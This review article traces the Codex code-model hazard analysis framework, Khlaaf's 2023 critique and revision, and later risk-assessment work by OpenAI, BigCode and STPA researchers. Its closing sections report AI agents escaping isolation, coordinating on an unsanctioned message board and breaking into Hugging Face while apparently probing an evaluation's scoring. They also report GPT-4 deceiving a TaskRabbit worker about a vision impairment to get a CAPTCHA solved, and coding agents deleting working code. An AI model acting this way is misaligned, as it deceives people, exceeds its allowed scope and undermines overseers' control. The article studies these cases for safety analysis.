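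Many of these hazards fit poorly into the severity table. A programmer who loses a job to automation suffers a serious loss, but not because the model's output injured, incited, discriminated against or misled anyone. A licensing lawsuit could cost millions of dollars. The military standard would rate that loss by its dollar amount, but the Codex table has no monetary scale. Although the six sources helped the team notice such hazards, the definitions of harm are little help in ranking them.

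### The controls

Khlaaf and colleagues separate controls that developers could use immediately from long-term ones that might need new research or years of investment. The simplest immediate control is documentation, in which developers would tell users that the code comes with no guarantee of correctness, how much expertise they need to check it, and whether anyone has certified the system for safety-critical work. Developers would also give users and other affected people a way to report problems.

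The authors suggest treating rate limits as a primary tool until a developer is highly confident that it has dealt with all potential hazards, even if the limits slow down honest customers. A developer that knew the normal volume of use could also spot unusual activity. Other controls work on the output. A filter could block toxic text before the user sees it, and the system could wait until the user's intention is clearer before completing a socially sensitive word. For example, it might complete "fem" as "female", but not "f".

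Some controls would encourage programmers to stay alert. The interface could highlight generated code or add a short delay between requests so that people have time to read the last suggestion. Software could also check the code automatically, though the most powerful checks, which use formal verification, did not suit the languages that Codex mainly wrote.

The long-term controls make deeper changes to the model. Developers could remove libraries that help with deepfakes or security exploits from the training data, or fine-tune the model on a small, carefully chosen dataset to reduce bias. They could also train it to ask about unclear parts of a request, and make its output follow the programming language's grammar so that safety tools can analyze it more easily. The authors also propose rewards for people who find bias, research on paying users whose data trains later models, and studies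 of the effect on jobs.

Khlaaf and colleagues do not rank these controls, because the best choice depends on the system and its costs. The military standard does rank types of control. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard by design, then change the design to reduce it, then add safety features, then add warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. This order puts removing a dangerous library from the training data above filtering the output, and both above documentation. The Codex controls that were quickest to introduce mostly rank low in this order.

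"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" recommends choosing controls by the ALARP principle, which requires the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". It cites Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 for the principle. A developer weighs the safety benefit of each control against the money and time it takes. The time programmers would lose to the delay between requests is easy to estimate, but the paper doesn't measure how many bad suggestions they would catch because of the pause. The developer, which would also pay for the control, therefore has to guess whether the delay is worthwhile.

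## Criticism, revision and later use

The most detailed published criticism of the framework comes from Khlaaf, one of its two primary authors, who by March 2023 was working at the security firm Trail of Bits. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) approves of the earlier paper's choice of a military standard that covers whole systems, but finds that the paper did not make clear how to carry out the assessment for a model with many applications, such as GPT-3. Khlaaf also finds its hazard sources "too general to derive a systematic approach" to finding hazards. A team looking for hazards under "applications", for example, has no procedure to follow and cannot tell when it has finished.

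Trail of Bits announced the paper in *We need a new way to measure AI security*, alongside a new commercial service for assessing AI systems, so it stood to gain if readers found existing methods inadequate. Still, both criticisms are easy to check against the 2022 text, and the text supports them.

### Fixing the use first

Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, which states the conditions under which designers expect a system to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants assessors to evaluate an AI system separately for each intended use.

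The 2023 paper divides the domain into five categories, each of which becomes a column in the hazard table. A sample row covers a program that looks for cancer in images of skin:

- Application or domain: human health.
- Users or agents: the end user. Other entries in this category include people whose data went into the model and people who supervise it.
- Vector, the part of the system through which the hazard arises: the training data.
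- Protected characteristics: race.
- Assets, the things an organization has to protect: data.

The hazard is that the training images do not properly represent some groups of people. The program is more likely to miss a cancer on non-white skin or mistake it for something harmless. Khlaaf rates this 2B (critical and probable) and leaves the columns for mitigations and the later rating blank. The 2 seems inconsistent with the severity table, since an undetected skin cancer can kill and the table puts death in category 1.

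The extra columns are an improvement because assessors have to consider every category, even one that seems to carry no risk. A team that had never thought about skin colour, for example, would have to ask about it. But the analysis also takes much more work. Khlaaf lists eight main kinds of user or agent, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets, and asks assessors to consider how they interact. Taking one from each list gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations for a single application. Assessors could dismiss most of these quickly, but deciding which ones to dismiss takes the same expert judgement that the 2022 method relied on.

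The classifier is also an easy case because its purpose is clear. The 2022 framework had trouble with models whose uses nobody can list. The design domain also does not improve the weakest part of the rating, the probability letter. Khlaaf puts the estimation of likelihood outside the paper's scope.

### New wording for severity

The 2023 paper keeps the four severity categories but rewords them. In 2022, discrimination counted as critical only if it might put several people in hospital. The 2023 version requires only that it may cause mental or physical harm. It also restores losses of property and other assets to the severity table, rated as significant, considerable, moderate or negligible, but without the military standard's dollar amounts.

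The revision also creates a gap. Khlaaf removed permanent partial disability and injury from the critical category, while the major category still covers injury to only "a few individuals". A fault that permanently injures a hundred people therefore does not clearly fit any category, unless assessors treat it as direct harm, which the revision still classes as catastrophic, however mild. The appendix that should define direct harm omits the definitions of the losses. It also omits the decisions attached to the 20 risk codes, so a reader would not know what to do about the skin-cancer program.

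### Intent, safety and random failure

More broadly, Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for using "safety" to mean value alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, what people want from a system is a requirement, while safety concerns the harm the system may do to others even when it fully meets that requirement. For example, if a criminal asks Codex for a program that encrypts every file in a folder, Codex meets the user's intent by writing one that works, but the criminal can then use it to lock a victim out of their files.

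The 2022 framework is largely consistent with Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety. It lists alignment as one of six hazard sources, and in its weapons example the model does what its user asks. Khlaaf criticizes developers who treat alignment as a substitute for safety work. They could object that human values include not hurting third parties, so a well-aligned model would refuse to help a criminal. Khlaaf answers that complex systems cause unforeseen harm even when their specifications are well meant, so someone still has to assess the risks. This is a good argument for keeping risk assessment, but it is less persuasive as support for Khlaaf's further claim that alignment is not part of safety at all. In the buggy-prompt hazard, for instance, the model fails to do what the user intended, and this failure endangers other people.

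Khlaaf also objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, often with measured failure rates. This works for valves, which fail at random but at a fairly steady rate across a large number. Software faults are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and remain until someone changes the design. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program running at once wrongly access the same variable. Counting the resulting crashes does little to reveal the design mistake, and studying parts separately misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

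Software engineers usually build more rigorously where the hazard is worse. Standards such as IEC 61508 set a target, called a safety integrity level, and recommend techniques for reaching it. Khlaaf sees two obstacles to doing this with machine learning. The first is that nobody can quantify a model's failures well enough to set a tolerable level. The second is that techniques such as formal verification do not transfer, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

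Language models choose their output partly at random, so a developer can measure how often a given prompt produces a given fault. Chen and colleagues did this with their samples of encryption code, but they could not measure which prompts people would send in practice or what people would do with the answers.

### Judging a model before anyone knows its uses

Developers of general-purpose models can reasonably reply to Khlaaf that they must make release decisions before customers have thought of most of a model's uses, and that only they can make some of the changes that reduce risk, such as removing material from the training data. Attackers also will not stay inside a declared design domain.

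Some harms also depend very little on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 report on that model's risks, concentrated on content that could do harm "regardless of the context", such as help with planning an attack. The short encryption keys that Codex suggested are similar, since they are a mistake in both a bank's software and a chess club's website.

OpenAI acknowledges some of this reply's limits in the same report, conceding that context plays a key role in whether content eventually does harm. Its outside testers compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research, but they did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it for that purpose. Testing before release can establish what a model makes possible, but the probability of harm depends heavily on who uses the model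 and how.

A developer can assess a model for harms that would arise almost anywhere, and a hospital that adopts the model can assess its own use. Later in 2023, Khlaaf moved some way towards combining the two assessments in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, submitted to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Khlaaf kept the 2022 order of testing capabilities before assessing risks, but wanted the tests to be specific to an application.

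### What later work borrowed

The earliest borrowing came before the framework was public. Khlaaf and colleagues write in a footnote that Laura Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, took its code-related risks from the Codex paper. If so, the list of hazards first spread without the severity table or the risk index.

OpenAI cited the framework when it recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. It chose their fields of expertise partly based on risks already observed in AI systems, and its two references for those risks were the framework and Weidinger's taxonomy. Its report covers 12 kinds of risk, including overreliance and economic impacts, but does not use the framework's tables to give any of them a severity category or a probability letter.

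Khlaaf's 2023 paper had a clearer effect on the same report. In it, Khlaaf argues that AI developers misuse the term "red teaming", which in computer security means staging an attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. Probing a model for harmful answers is closer to stress testing. OpenAI wrote that it was working to adopt clearer terms, as the paper advised, though it kept "red team" in the report for consistency. Khlaaf had also commented on drafts of the report.

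Outside OpenAI, the BigCode project, which develops code-writing models, borrowed from the hazard list. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) cites the framework on the dangers of models helping to write malware and suggesting code with security flaws. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a later set of code models, cites the Codex paper for the finding that generated code can reflect stereotypes. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists the framework among its references.

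Only Khlaaf's own 2023 paper makes substantial reuse of the tables, and it also keeps the criticised hazard sources as a preliminary breakdown. Detailed discussion by people outside the original team is hard to find. Khlaaf also wrote the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the 2022 paper.

Some researchers have worked on the same problem without using the framework. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) presents a new way to assess the harmfulness of models used for programming, and cites the Codex paper but not the 2022 framework. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) does not cite the framework either, although it too proposes a risk matrix. The matrix rates each use of a language model by its potential impact and by its autonomy, which ranges from assisting a person to acting without oversight. For example, suggesting clearer wording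 for engineering requirements is low risk if an engineer approves every change, while telling people without legal training whether a law applies to them is high risk if no expert checks the answer.

Replacing probability with autonomy removes the need to estimate probabilities, which the Codex team found very difficult. It also brings the matrix closer to the military standard's method for software, which accounts for how much control a program has over the hardware.

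Other safety engineers have turned to STPA, Leveson's method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 paper on machine-learning software, describes how analysts work back from losses to hazards, then turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy. They also map who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that would be unsafe.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. One hazard it identifies is a tool emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors. STPA and the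 Codex framework both start from losses, but the later researchers could have taken that idea directly from Leveson, so the similarity is not evidence that they borrowed from Codex.

### OpenAI's later rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from new models, shares some features with the Codex table. In August 2024, according to its *GPT‑4o System Card*, the company scored risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the score was high or below.

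Like the Codex framework, this rule tied decisions to risk ratings, but it applied to whole models instead of single hazards. As OpenAI stated it, the rule also did not let managers accept a higher score.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes using safety cases and requiring reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This scope is wider than that of the Codex analysis, which used an API already serving customers as its reference point.

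Khlaaf had recommended safety cases to the US government in 2023, but with independent oversight. In the industries Khlaaf describes, a developer presents its evidence to a regulator, which grants a licence only if the argument is satisfactory. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires safety cases from makers of infusion pumps. Khlaaf also wanted legislatures and regulators to help set the acceptable level of risk, because otherwise companies with an interest in releasing their products would set it themselves. A developer's internal review can test the argument but does not provide independent oversight.

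These similarities are not evidence that OpenAI's current rules are based on the Codex framework. OpenAI could have adopted both risk ratings and safety cases from other industries, which were already using them.

### When the model acts by itself

Codex wrote code, and a person decided what to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

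The 2022 definitions might stretch to cover the break-in. Khlaaf and colleagues begin their definitions of all four losses with "Information created by or provided via the API", and an agent's commands are a kind of information. In one of their examples of direct harm, the API is involved in controlling a physical system that damages its surroundings. An assessor who already had the break-in in mind could probably find a row that fits it.

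The framework is much less likely to have led anyone to foresee the attack on Hugging Face. In all three published sample rows, the trigger is a person using the model, but no customer asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. The capability tests examined code that Codex wrote in response to a prompt, and none of the attributes covered whether many copies of a model could work together. Several controls, such as highlighting generated code and pausing between suggestions, depend on a programmer reading the output. Rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity would apply better to these agents.

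Khlaaf's design domain would have helped a little. The agents were supposed to operate in isolation, so an assessor could have asked what would happen if that isolation failed. But the "users or agents" category lists people and owners of data or models, not the model itself as an actor. The break-in was also both a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face, which blurs Khlaaf's distinction between safety, which protects the world from a system, and security, which protects a system from attackers.

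By 2023, OpenAI had begun testing whether its models could act independently. It gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The centre then tested whether the model could acquire resources and replicate. OpenAI reported that the versions tested were ineffective at this. In one exercise, though, the model pretended to have a vision impairment and got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

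*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies more ordinary failures of coding agents, using 185 research papers and 547 problem reports from GitHub. Its five-point severity scale, modelled on one for security flaws, gives the top score to an agent that deletes 3,000 lines of working code or wastes $2,400 on cloud computing. A $2,400 loss would be negligible under the military standard but could be catastrophic under the 2022 Codex table. The GitHub reports give future assessors the record of past failures that the Codex team lacked, but estimating probabilities would also require a count of how often agents did the same work safely.

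Khlaaf had already warned that hazard analysis should not be the only technique, and suggested STPA as one way to study behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. STPA suits the Hugging Face case because it covers commands as well as outputs. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An STPA analyst would ask how that order could come too late, or never come because nobody was watching the message board.
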